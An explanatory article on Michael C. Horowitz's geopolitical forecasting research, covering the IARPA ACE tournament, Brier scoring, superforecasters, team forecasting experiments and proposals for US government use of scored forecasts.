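# Michael C. Horowitz's research on geopolitical forecasting, from the Good Judgment Project to surveys of AI researchers

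## The forecasting tournament: Horowitz's part, the scoring and the best forecasters

Geopolitical forecasting is the practice of estimating how likely political events are, such as a president losing office by a given date or a country testing a nuclear weapon. Governments have always made such forecasts, mostly in words. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence agency paid researchers to give numerical probabilities instead, and scored their forecasts. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania. Michael C. Horowitz, a political scientist at the same university, joined the project in 2012 and co-wrote several of the resulting studies.

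Horowitz's background is in the study of how weapons and military methods spread, not in the psychology of judgment. His CV lists a Harvard doctorate, a post at Pennsylvania from 2007 and a long record of research on topics from nuclear arms and suicide bombing to drones (Horowitz, 2024). He was also a deputy assistant secretary at the Department of Defense from 2022 to 2024.

### Why IARPA ran a tournament, and how

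The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, sponsored the contest. Those services had missed the plot behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and, within a few years, made the opposite error by reporting weapons of mass destruction in Iraq that were not there. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) call the usual reaction to such failures "accountability ping-pong". Analysts criticised for missing a threat start to raise more alarms, while those criticised for a false alarm start to raise fewer, and neither change makes them more accurate. The paper proposes scoring forecasts over many years, so that analysts are not judged by their latest mistake.

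Matheny (2010), an IARPA official, presented the agency's own case for the tournament to prospective bidders in *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*. He said that intelligence forecasts were typically qualitative, that single analysts or small groups made most of them, and that disagreements were generally not quantified. He did not mention 11 September or Iraq. Mellers and colleagues present the tournament as a response to a 2011 National Academy of Sciences report, but Matheny's briefing dates from May 2010, so the plan came before the report.

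Five teams began competing in September 2011 (Good Judgment Project, 2012). Each team recruited its own forecasters and could collect and combine their judgments as it liked. IARPA chose the questions, which kept teams from picking easy ones. Horowitz wrote in 2013 that IARPA posed about 100 to 150 questions a year, on subjects such as the Syrian civil war and the stability of the eurozone. Every day, each team had to combine the guesses of hundreds or thousands of people into one forecast per question.

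The questions had to be worded so that nobody could dispute the answers afterwards. One concerned a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China in 2012, and IARPA defined "significant" as at least 20 infections and five casualties. The question opened on 21 February and was due to close on 30 December, or earlier if such an outbreak occurred. Questions stayed open for an average of 109 days, with a range of 2 to 418. Forecasters could change their probabilities at any time until a question closed.

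One rival team, led by Draper Laboratory, worked on software that gave most weight to analysts with good records in particular fields, according to Draper. Matheny's plan called for combined forecasts that beat a simple average of all estimates by 20% in the first year and 65% in the fourth. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reported that IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after year two and kept only the Good Judgment Project.

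In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) put the Good Judgment Project's lead over the other teams at 40%. They credited recruitment, training and a more engaging work environment with roughly 10% each, and the formulas for combining forecasts with a further 35% over simple averaging. Horowitz's two 2015 papers are about the forecasters rather than the formulas.

### Horowitz's role and his questions about experts

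Horowitz joined the Good Judgment team after the tournament's first season. In a June 2012 guest post for the political science blog Duck of Minerva, he wrote that Tetlock had invited him, Richard Herrmann of Ohio State University and others to join. He joked that, since the team had already dominated the first year, his arrival could only make things worse. Later that year he described himself as "part of the Good Judgment Team run by Phil Tetlock and Barbara Mellers" and promised a call for volunteers, "no professional expertise required".

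These posts document only one of Horowitz's duties, recruiting forecasters. His CV gives no title or duties in the project, and he is the eighth of ten authors on *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. A decade later, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz 2022) still named Mellers and Tetlock as the leaders, so Horowitz was a member of the research team rather than its head.

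Horowitz brought a political scientist's interest in experts. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, who had trouble beating even simple statistical models. According to a passage from Horowitz's post preserved on The Monkey Cage, Jacqueline Stevens cited the book in the New York Times to argue that political scientists forecast badly. Horowitz thought she had misread Tetlock. He wanted to know when an expert does better than an educated newspaper reader.

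Horowitz thought experts might have an advantage because they know procedure. Someone who knows the date of the next NATO summit, for example, can better judge whether Macedonia will join the alliance by April 2013. Experts might also understand a situation better on the day a question opens, then lose that advantage as everyone else reads the news. He wondered whether experts who saw the forecasts of a crowd or a market would improve on them or stubbornly make them worse. He also suspected that experts' advantage could vary by subject, and might be greater for a Venezuelan election than for the use of military force.

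He also reported an early finding, based on "a small number of questions" from year one, that experts seemed to update faster than educated members of the public when events changed. He gave neither the number of questions nor the size of the difference, so the finding is tentative. It also fits poorly with the idea of a fading advantage, since people who update faster should pull further ahead as news comes in.

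By late 2013 Horowitz's emphasis had changed, and he wrote that the project's best forecasters were typically talented, highly motivated amateurs rather than subject specialists. This contradicts the earlier finding less than it seems to. If nine in ten volunteers were amateurs, they would fill most of the top places even if each expert were twice as likely to reach them. Comparing the two groups would require the success rate within each, which Horowitz did not give.

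No publication title on Horowitz's CV mentions a comparison of experts with amateurs, so the list doesn't show whether the 2012 questions were answered. Titles are weak evidence, though, and his 2021 handbook chapter "Forecasting Political Events" is broad enough that it could include such a result.

### How the scoring worked

ACE measured accuracy with the Brier score. The score is the sum, across all possible answers, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if that answer came true, 0 if it did not). Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

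Suppose a question stays open for 30 days and the event happens. A forecaster says 60% for the first 15 days. Each of those days scores

(1 − 0.60)² + (0 − 0.40)² = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.

She then reads something convincing and moves to 85% for the remaining 15 days, each of which scores

(1 − 0.85)² + (0 − 0.15)² = 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.045.

Her score for the question is the average over all 30 days, (15 × 0.32 + 15 × 0.045) / 30 = 0.1825. It would have been about 0.09 if she had raised her forecast after 5 days, and about 0.27 if she had waited 25. She ends at 85% in every case, so a score from the last day alone would not reflect how early she changed her forecast. If the event doesn't happen, though, a day at 85% scores 1.445, twice as bad as the 0.72 for a day at 60%.

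Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 by saying so. Exaggerating to 90% or hedging to 50% worsens the expected score to 0.50. Statisticians call a rule with this property "strictly proper".

Calibration is a narrower idea. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee a good score. A person who answers 50% to everything is perfectly calibrated whenever half the events occur, but still scores 0.5. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, calculates that a calibrated forecaster who always says 80% would score 0.32. One who always says 93% would score about 0.13. A better score also requires discrimination, which means giving sharply different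 probabilities to events that happen and events that don't.

Sources may report scores on different scales. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula used here but prints a score of 0.16 for a 60% forecast that comes true, while the formula yields 0.32.

### What went with accuracy

The Good Judgment Project ran its side of the tournament as an experiment. In the first year it assigned 1,593 people at random to nine groups. A third of the groups worked alone, a third worked alone but could see how the crowd's estimates were spread, and a third worked in online teams of about 15. In each third, one group was trained in probabilistic reasoning, one in building scenarios and one not at all. Those trained in probabilistic reasoning learned to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates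 and to watch for biases such as wishful thinking. In the second year the project tested only the probability training and the teams, which had worked best, against no training and solitary work.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers both years, with more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. Forecasting skill turned out to be real and fairly stable. The average Brier score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who spread probability evenly over the possible answers. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years, whereas their scores would have converged if accuracy had been mostly luck.

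Because people could choose which questions to answer, the researchers adjusted each score for question difficulty when they analyzed individuals. The table gives the correlations with that adjusted score. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative correlation means that people with more of the quality tended to make better forecasts.

| Quality | Measure | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
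| Intelligence | Combined score on reasoning tests | −0.22 |
| Political knowledge | Combined score on two current-affairs tests | −0.22 |
| Open-mindedness | Questionnaire on weighing evidence against one's own views | −0.10 |
| Training | Probability training or none | −0.17 |
| Teamwork | Team or solitary work | −0.30 |
| Deliberation | Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Updating | Number of forecasts per question | −0.49 |
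| Breadth | Number of questions attempted | 0.07 (not significant) |

Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a multiple correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, while updating and deliberation together had one of 0.54. With all seven significant variables included, the correlation was 0.64, which means they accounted for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. Mellers and colleagues calculated that figure from the same data they used to fit the model, and they note that it would be lower in a new sample.

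Open-mindedness significantly predicted accuracy by itself, but it added nothing detectable in a regression that also included intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork. A fuller model gave it a small direct effect. Two related measures, the wish for quick closure and whether people described themselves as a "fox" who knows many things or a "hedgehog" who knows one big thing, did not significantly predict accuracy. Mellers and Horowitz wrote in an article for general readers, carried by Good Authority, that people who forecast on more questions had a decisive edge, but their own paper found no such relation.

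Of these factors, updating has by far the strongest link to accuracy and is the hardest to interpret. The average participant made only 1.58 forecasts per question, so a person who returned even two or three times was unusual. Participants chose whether to update, and those who did may simply have cared more. Part of the link is also nearly automatic, because a later forecast can draw on more news and has less time left to go wrong. When Mellers and colleagues reran their model on first forecasts only, the effect of updating disappeared, as they had expected, while the other associations stayed strong. Once the model allowed for their other qualities, frequent updaters were no more accurate than others at the start, and their advantage came from their later forecasts.

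Raw ability also mattered less over time. The correlation between accuracy and a test of abstract pattern-finding fell from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50. This fits the view that practice makes up for some differences in talent, but the study had no group that went without practice, so other explanations are possible.

The political knowledge score is the closest this paper comes to Horowitz's interest in experts. People who know more about current affairs forecast somewhat better, but a general true-or-false test is a poor measure of the expertise someone gains from a career spent studying Syria.

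### Why the superforecasters stayed on top

After the first season, the project put its top 2% of forecasters in five elite teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. It repeated the selection each year. Tetlock and colleagues had informally asked experts what to expect, and the experts disagreed sharply. Pessimists predicted regression toward the mean, because anyone who comes first among thousands has probably had some luck, and luck does not carry over. Optimists thought that ability would last and that working with other top forecasters would improve it.

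*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), which Horowitz wrote with Mellers, Tetlock and others, reports that the elite forecasters, or superforecasters, stayed accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. It offers four explanations that reinforce one another: cognitive ability and style, skills specific to the task, motivation, and a richer environment. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, they scored higher on intelligence tests, were more competitive and changed their minds more readily, and they shared more news and asked their teammates more questions. The fine distinctions they made between probabilities also helped, since their accuracy fell when the researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest tenth.

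The claim that superforecasters did not regress to the mean applies to them as a group. About 70% of individual superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, by Kokotajlo's summary, and across all forecasters the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. That is high for a field in which sceptics had expected accuracy to depend only on luck. Even so, with that correlation, a group two standard deviations above average in one year should be only about 1.3 above it in the next, if nothing else changes.

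But the project selected these people, gave them a flattering name and grouped them together at the same time. If the group did not slip, its new surroundings probably made up for any luck it had lost. The paper's conclusion that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created" is fair, but the design makes it impossible to tell how large each part is. To find out, the project would have had to leave a random half of its top scorers in ordinary teams under an ordinary label. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged the gap in 2014 and listed among their open questions how well the "supers" would have done without the name.

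### Who the forecasters were

The forecasters were not representative of the public. To enter, they needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests. In the 743-person sample, 83% were men, 76% were US citizens and almost two thirds had postgraduate training. They scored about as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a short test of whether people can resist an obvious but wrong answer.

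Such a sample probably makes ability look less important than it is, because when nearly everyone is clever, differences in cleverness can explain little of why some people forecast better than others. The problem is worst for the numeracy test. Between 86% and 93% of people got each of its three items right, so it could hardly rank them, and its weak correlation with accuracy is almost no evidence about whether numeracy matters.

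Participants were selected by more than education. The analysis included only people who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts. It excluded the elite teams, although Mellers and colleagues report that including them did not change the results. Participants received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy, plus a $100 bonus for returning. People who keep forecasting on those terms like doing it. Because training was randomly assigned, it is reasonable to believe that it helped volunteers of this kind. There is much less reason to expect the same benefit for an intelligence analyst who forecasts because a manager requires it and who faces vaguer questions. In the analyst's job, missing an attack also does far more harm than a false alarm, whereas the Brier score penalizes both errors equally.

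## Organising a team that forecasts well

Governments usually make foreign policy judgments in groups. Teams of analysts write assessments, and officials discuss them together before they reach a president. The psychologist Irving Janis thought such groups were prone to groupthink, in which members want agreement so badly that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. They consider few options, ignore evidence against the one they favour and make no plans for its failure. But a group also knows more than any one of its members, and members can catch one another's mistakes.

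Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, used the Good Judgment Project to find out when groups forecast better than individuals and what the better teams do differently. A 1996 review by Norbert Kerr and others had found groups more biased than individuals in most experiments and less biased in some. The older evidence was poor because case studies of policy disasters made it hard to isolate any one cause, and laboratory experiments on groupthink usually gave strangers a single task, with no chance to learn from their mistakes. The project's teams spent months forecasting real events together and learned afterwards who had been right.

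### Teams against individuals

The June 2018 manuscript covers 982 people in the second and third years of the tournament. Some worked alone and others in teams of 12 to 15, again by random assignment. Team members talked in an online forum, mostly under pseudonyms, and had no appointed leader. Each member entered a probability, and they didn't have to agree. The team's score on a question was the average of its members' scores. Members could see how accurate each teammate had been and how their team ranked against the others.

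These rules remove much of what Janis blamed for groupthink. Members have no boss to please, don't have to produce a unanimous answer, and earn standing by being right. The tournament could therefore show how well teams designed to resist groupthink do, but not how often ordinary committees succumb to it.

Horowitz and colleagues compared the groups by measuring how many standard deviations each forecaster's Brier score on a question was from everyone's average on that question, then reversing the sign so that higher was better. Ordinary teams did only slightly better than individuals, while top teams, made up of superforecasters, did much better than both. The manuscript's conclusion that forecasting teams "far outperformed individuals" is therefore true only of the top teams.

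Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, had already found that random assignment to ordinary teams had a clear effect on accuracy. The test statistics for working alone or together were F(2, 1586) = 60.68 in the first year and F(1, 882) = 62.76 in the second, far beyond what chance would produce. By the usual conversion, the way people worked accounted for about 7% of the variation in their accuracy in each year. In the second year, this was a gap of about half a standard deviation between team members and people working alone.

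The half-standard-deviation gap and the "slightly better" result are measured on different scales. The 2014 figure measures the gap against the spread of people's average scores. Horowitz and colleagues measured it against the spread of scores on single questions, which is wider because luck matters more on one question than over a year. The same gap therefore looks smaller on their scale. The two papers also share the second year's data, so neither independently confirms the other.

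The raw Brier scores are easier to read. These are the second-year averages, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

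Averaged across training conditions, team members had about 11% less error than individuals in the first week and 36% less in the last week. Medical Xpress (2015) reported an overall advantage of about 10%, which doesn't show this growth. Teams seem to have helped most once their members had news to share.

In the first year, forecasters who worked alone but could see the crowd's estimates did better than those who could not, and teams did better still. The test statistics imply that each step was worth about a third of a standard deviation, so roughly half the gain was available without any discussion. Discussion may not explain all of the other half, because the project also taught team members how to explain their forecasts and criticise one another's constructively.

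Mellers recounts in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that a 2024 reanalysis by Hauenstein and others concluded that both teams and training had harmed forecasting ability. The reanalysis used a model to separate a person's ability from their choice of questions and the timing of their forecasts. Hauenstein and others argued that people could look accurate by picking easy questions and answering late. Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts are themselves skills that accurate forecasters need.

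The 2014 paper partly answers the objection. It adjusts scores for question difficulty, and the team effect remained when Mellers and colleagues controlled for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of updates. Neither adjustment accounts for people answering only the questions they know about, and team members did attempt fewer questions than individuals. This matters if an agency needs an answer to every question by a deadline, because it then gains nothing from its analysts' skill at choosing questions. Mellers has proposed a joint experiment with her critics in which everyone would forecast the same events during the same period.

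### What an invitation to a top team did

Horowitz and colleagues tested whether top teams did well simply because they contained the best people. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares people on either side of a cutoff. After the first year, the project ranked the forecasters in each experimental group by their average Brier score, counting a skipped question as an average result. It invited people in the top 2% who had answered at least 45 questions to join a top team. Near the cutoff, differences in score were tiny and partly luck, so people who just qualified should have been about as good as those who just missed. If second-year accuracy jumps at the cutoff, the invitation is the likely cause.

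The regression predicts each person's second-year accuracy from their first-year score and whether they received an invitation. Including the first-year score accounts for the tendency of good forecasters to remain good. Horowitz and colleagues estimate the remaining jump, which the invitation explains, at 0.265 on the standardised scale, with a standard error of 0.035 and a 95% interval from about 0.20 to 0.33. That is a large effect on a yearly average, in which much of the luck on single questions has cancelled out. The estimate hardly changed when they added other measures of first-year accuracy, or when they let the relation between the two years differ above and below the cutoff.

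Some people declined the invitation. Comparing members with non-members would have confused the effect of the team with the keenness of those who accepted, so Horowitz and colleagues counted everyone invited, including those who declined. This probably understates the benefit to those who joined.

The design has some smaller weaknesses. When someone declined, the project invited the next person in line, so the last person on the list had always accepted. The analysis left out anyone who answered fewer than 30 questions in the second year, and the invitation itself may have affected who kept going. The manuscript also doesn't mention limiting the analysis to people near the cutoff, so the estimate depends partly on how well the regression line fits forecasters far below the cutoff. These problems are probably minor compared with a jump of this size.

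The cause of the jump is harder to identify. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that the invited forecasters improved for reasons related to the team, "not just because the teams are made up of smart individuals". The regression rules out a forecaster's own ability as the explanation, but not the ability of her teammates, because an invitation gave her eleven excellent ones. Invited forecasters also received the superforecaster title and, if they hadn't already had it, training. People who just missed the cutoff stayed in various groups, where some worked alone and some were untrained. The 0.265 therefore includes any gain from joining a team of any kind.

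Horowitz and colleagues point out that training cannot explain all of the improvement, since ordinary teams with the same training did worse. That is right, but it doesn't show how much each factor contributed. They could have compared the invited forecasters only with people who narrowly missed an invitation and were working in trained ordinary teams. Any remaining improvement would then have come mostly from better teammates and higher status.

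Effort may explain part of the effect. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. A manager who can recruit the best performers may not care what causes the effect, but the estimate is little help in predicting whether average staff would improve as much by working together.

### What the better teams wrote

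Forecasters could explain each forecast in a comment that their teammates could read. Horowitz and colleagues studied these comments to look for habits that distinguished the better teams. People working alone and people in untrained teams rarely wrote more than one comment on a question. Trained teams wrote more, and top teams wrote the most. Members of top teams also wrote longer first comments, and more of their discussion came after the first comment.

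Top teams also shared the discussion more evenly. Their most active member typically wrote 3 to 6 times as many comments on a question as the average member. In other teams, trained or not, the most active member wrote at least 8 times the average on about half the questions. In a team of 12, a member who writes 8 times the average writes two thirds of all the comments.

Horowitz and colleagues interpret a high ratio as one person dominating the conversation, but the ratio also rises when a team writes very little. If a team of 12 writes only one comment, the ratio is 12, the highest possible. Untrained teams wrote few comments, so this probably explains some of their high ratios.

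Teams in which a larger share of members commented were more accurate, even after an adjustment for training and top-team status. The benefit levelled off once about 40% of the team took part. But only top teams exceeded that share, and the adjustment removes much of their advantage, so the 40% figure doesn't reliably show how much participation is enough.

Horowitz and colleagues then analysed what the comments were about using a structural topic model, a statistical method that finds sets of words that tend to occur together and treats each comment as a mixture of these "topics". The researchers chose the number of topics, 45, and decided what each one meant. They included only each team member's first comment on a question and removed words that appeared on just a few questions, so that the topics would capture ways of arguing rather than country names.

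One topic contained the language of teamwork, such as thanking teammates or following their lead, another the language of finding and sharing information, and a third the language of probability. A single comment could combine these topics. One forecaster had planned to skip a question about a Turkish referendum but made a forecast after reading a teammate's links. Another posted a rough calculation of the chance that a price would reach a certain level, checked it against option prices and asked for criticism.

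The main test used 8,662 comments from top teams to examine whether the mixture of topics predicted the writer's final accuracy on the question. Neither teamwork language nor information language alone had a detectable relation to accuracy. Probability language alone was associated with slightly lower accuracy, although the estimate was imprecise. Comments that combined teamwork language with information or probability language were associated with higher accuracy, with interactions of 2.86 (standard error 1.15) for information and 2.21 (standard error 1.18) for probability.

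These coefficients make the effects look larger than they are, because the model multiplies together two topics' shares of a comment, each between 0 and 1. For a comment that is 20% teamwork and 20% information sharing, the interaction adds 2.86 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.11 standard deviations of accuracy.

The evidence is also fairly weak. The result for probability language misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers singled out a few topics from 45. They found the pattern only in top teams. Teammates who read one another's comments may also end up with similar forecasts, so the 8,662 comments provide less information than the same number of independent comments would. The 2018 abstract stated that teams that engaged more explicitly in probabilistic reasoning "also excelled". The published abstract, in Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2019), omits that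 sentence but still recommends reasoning that guards against bias.

Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the work is observational, since nobody assigned teams at random to talk more or to share the talking evenly. Lively discussion may improve forecasts, but people who care about forecasting will also comment more and forecast better. A member who has just found a useful article also has more to write about. The researchers wanted later studies to separate the value of new information from that of better analysis. *Compromising improves forecasting* (Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami, 2023) cites later work by Satopää and others, which attributes about half of the gains from discussion among competitive forecasters to a reduction in random error, a quarter to better information and a quarter to less bias.

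### Building a team, and where the lesson stops

Someone setting up a forecasting team can rely most on the findings from the project's randomised experiments. Ordinary volunteers forecast better in teams, and a training module of about 45 minutes improved forecasts for the rest of the year. Teamwork and training partly substitute for each other, since people with neither did much worse than everyone else. There is also a good case for grouping the best performers together, as long as the organisation can identify them from a record of scored forecasts. Encouraging more members to comment is sensible and takes little effort, but the evidence doesn't show how much it would help.

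Members should also keep giving their own probabilities, which the organisation can then average. Suppose one member says 60% and another 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.32 and 0.02, an average of 0.17. The average of their forecasts is 75%, which scores better, at 0.125. If the event doesn't happen, the averaged forecast again scores 0.045 better than the two members do on average. Ferreiro and colleagues found this advantage at every stage they examined, in 88 of the project's teams and 382 yes-or-no questions. Because the Brier score squares errors, an averaged forecast can never score worse than its contributors do on average, so only the size of the gain was in doubt.

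Discussion within a team does not always protect forecasters from surprises. One question was whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed quietly. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Those scores correspond to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. This is only one question, and the low forecasts may have been reasonable.

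Unlike these teams, policy groups often have to reach a consensus, which brings back the pressure to agree that separate forecasts remove. Their members have ranks and know one another's names, so a junior analyst who disagrees takes a risk that a pseudonymous volunteer doesn't. Many of their problems have no end date, so nobody can settle who was right and members can't earn influence through accuracy. Horowitz and colleagues accept most of these limits. They compare their teams more to working-level analysts, some of whom already collaborate online, than to the people who make the final decisions.

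Experiments on group decisions have been less encouraging. Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments on groups to study biases that push people towards aggressive choices. These were the tendencies to take more risks when losing, to assume that an act was deliberate because it did harm, and to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Groups were just as susceptible as individuals. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Joshua Kertzer added in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn't just one man making call?* (2022) that deciding together may even make people more willing to take risks after a loss.

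These findings don't contradict the tournament results, because the tasks were different. Forecasters eventually learn whether an event happened and can copy teammates who are consistently right. But how much risk to accept after a military setback is partly a matter of preference, and a group's choice can't be proved wrong by scoring it.

The two studies conflict on hierarchy. Horowitz and colleagues concluded from their comment data that teams dominated by a few members do worse. Kertzer and colleagues ran an experiment with hierarchical and horizontal groups, and neither structure significantly reduced the biases. Their experiment is stronger evidence about hierarchy, although it measured bias in decisions, not accuracy in forecasts. A ministry that flattened its committees without also scoring their forecasts would have little reason to expect less hawkish decisions.

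## Getting governments to use scored forecasts

The US intelligence services paid for a tested way of forecasting through the ACE tournament, which ended in 2015, but made almost no use of it in the years that followed. Horowitz took up this problem as director of Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. In February 2021, he and his colleagues Julia Ciocca, Lauren Kahn and Christian Ruhl published a white paper, *Keeping Score*. That May, Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) made the same case to a wider audience in *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future*, an article for the website Lawfare.

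### The proposal

Under the proposal, analysts would write questions that events can settle and answer them with numerical probabilities, and their agency would track the analysts' accuracy. The forecasts would supplement ordinary analysis.

Part of the case for scored forecasts is that words hide large differences in probability. Ciocca and colleagues give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion. In 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put its chance of success at 30%, but the report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", and he took it as encouragement. *Keeping Score* gives the example of a yearly pandemic risk that jumps from 1% to 5%. An analyst could call either risk "unlikely", but the chance of at least one pandemic in a decade would rise from about 10% to about 40%.

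The pandemic example is a better argument for stating forecasts as numbers than for scoring them. If the true risk is 5%, an analyst who says 1% can expect a Brier score only 0.0032 worse than one who says 5%, because the expected penalty is twice the square of the error. An agency would need a very long record, or a great many similar questions, to tell which analyst was right.

Horowitz and his co-authors preferred prediction polls to prediction markets. A market needs enough traders to work well, but a classified network keeps most people out, so the market's operators have to use software that simulates a busy market. Polls are also simpler, since an analyst can enter a probability without learning to trade. The argument for polls is weaker on accuracy, since *Crowd Prediction Systems*, which used data from a large forecasting competition, found markets and team-based polls statistically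 tied. Small elite crowds beat larger ones under both systems, so whom an agency recruits may matter more than which system it chooses.

The white paper also called for both classified and unclassified platforms. An open platform attracts more people and makes results easier to share, while a closed one lets officials discuss secret material and is harder for a hostile government to manipulate. But *Keeping Score* cites experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret, which could make forecasts on a classified platform less accurate.

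Another recommendation was flexible leaderboards. Rankings motivate competitive people, but a single permanent table could embarrass people near the bottom and discourage newcomers. An agency could avoid some of this by starting a new table each season or ranking offices instead of individuals.

Finally, *Keeping Score* recommended requiring analysts to use the forecasts in their reports. In the Lawfare article, the same four people asked agencies only to encourage this. They wanted the intelligence community to run the system, with the White House's science and technology office as a fallback.

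### Did forecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

*Keeping Score* repeats the claim that top forecasters without access to classified information beat intelligence analysts by 30%. The figure became public in November 2013, when the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius attributed it to a participant in the project. Ruhl later said that someone had leaked the results to Ignatius.

The study that people usually cite for the claim came later. Seth Goldstein, who ran the programme at IARPA, and others wrote it in 2015 as part of a case study by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the government. It covers 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when Ignatius wrote. His figure may have come from the previous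 year's results, but they do not know.

Goldstein and his co-authors compared the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where officials traded points on a classified network, with a formula called All Surveys Logit. The formula combined recent forecasts from both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, so the study was not a comparison of superforecasters with analysts. It gave more weight to people with better records and more relevant expertise, then "extremised" the combined forecast by moving it towards 0 or 100%. One way to extremise is to square the odds, which turns a forecast of 70% into about 84%. The formula's average Brier score was about 0.15, against 0.23 for the classified market, a difference of 34.7% before rounding.

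The research consultancy Arb criticised the popular version of the claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). Arb notes that the Good Judgment Project's own prediction market did only about as well as the classified one. A simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the intelligence community. Some of the 34.7% therefore probably came from the formula, and analysts might have closed much of the gap if someone had combined their probabilities the same way. Goldstein and his co-authors also chose the formula after seeing the results, although they reported that several others were within 2% of it.

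The formula may not be the only explanation. In the tournament's fourth year, the project ran a prediction market only for superforecasters, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that it was about as accurate as All Surveys Logit on the same questions. This suggests that recruiting excellent forecasters can improve accuracy as much as a sophisticated formula can. But nobody has published a comparison of that market with the classified one.

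It is also unclear whether the classified market represented expert opinion. Replying to Arb, Ruhl said that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble for fun. He thought forecasting platforms were more useful for identifying experts than for beating them. Arb found only one study, unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. The forecasters had an advantage of about 3%.

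The evidence does support the narrower claim that volunteers using public information, with their forecasts combined by a good formula, beat the intelligence services' own prediction market by about a third on one year's questions. That is a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't show how much, if at all, an individual superforecaster would beat an individual analyst.

Intelligence services mostly deliver written reports, which are harder to score than a prediction market. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had readers estimate the probabilities that reports implied, and found the US intelligence community's classified prediction market more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, disputed this. People in the market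 had volunteered to forecast, received clear feedback and could update their estimates, whereas analysts writing a report often have one deadline. The reports' measured accuracy also depended partly on who read them. Readers' average scores for the same kind of material ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and those who forecast well themselves tended to find more accurate forecasts in the reports.

### Why the intelligence services ignored their own market

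The classified market began in 2010 and attracted an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates cited it over its lifetime. The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the whole community, took responsibility for the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA decided that running a permanent service was outside its research mandate, and funding ended in 2020. The ACE polls had even less influence. The Good Judgment Project's training module circulated among analysts, but no interviewee knew of any attempt to use the polls' forecasts in finished reports.

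To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. The interviewees had worked in government for a median of 12 years, in jobs ranging from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. The researchers sorted the answers under five possible obstacles they had chosen in advance, and an answer could count towards more than one.

| Obstacle | Interviewees | Typical comment |
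|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% (15) | Using forecasts does nothing for an analyst's career, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% (14) | Decision-makers can't act on a probability, and the programme needs a senior champion |
| Doubts or ignorance about accuracy | 48% (12) | People need to see the platforms' record |
| Ease of use | 8% (2) | Busy analysts have no time to experiment |
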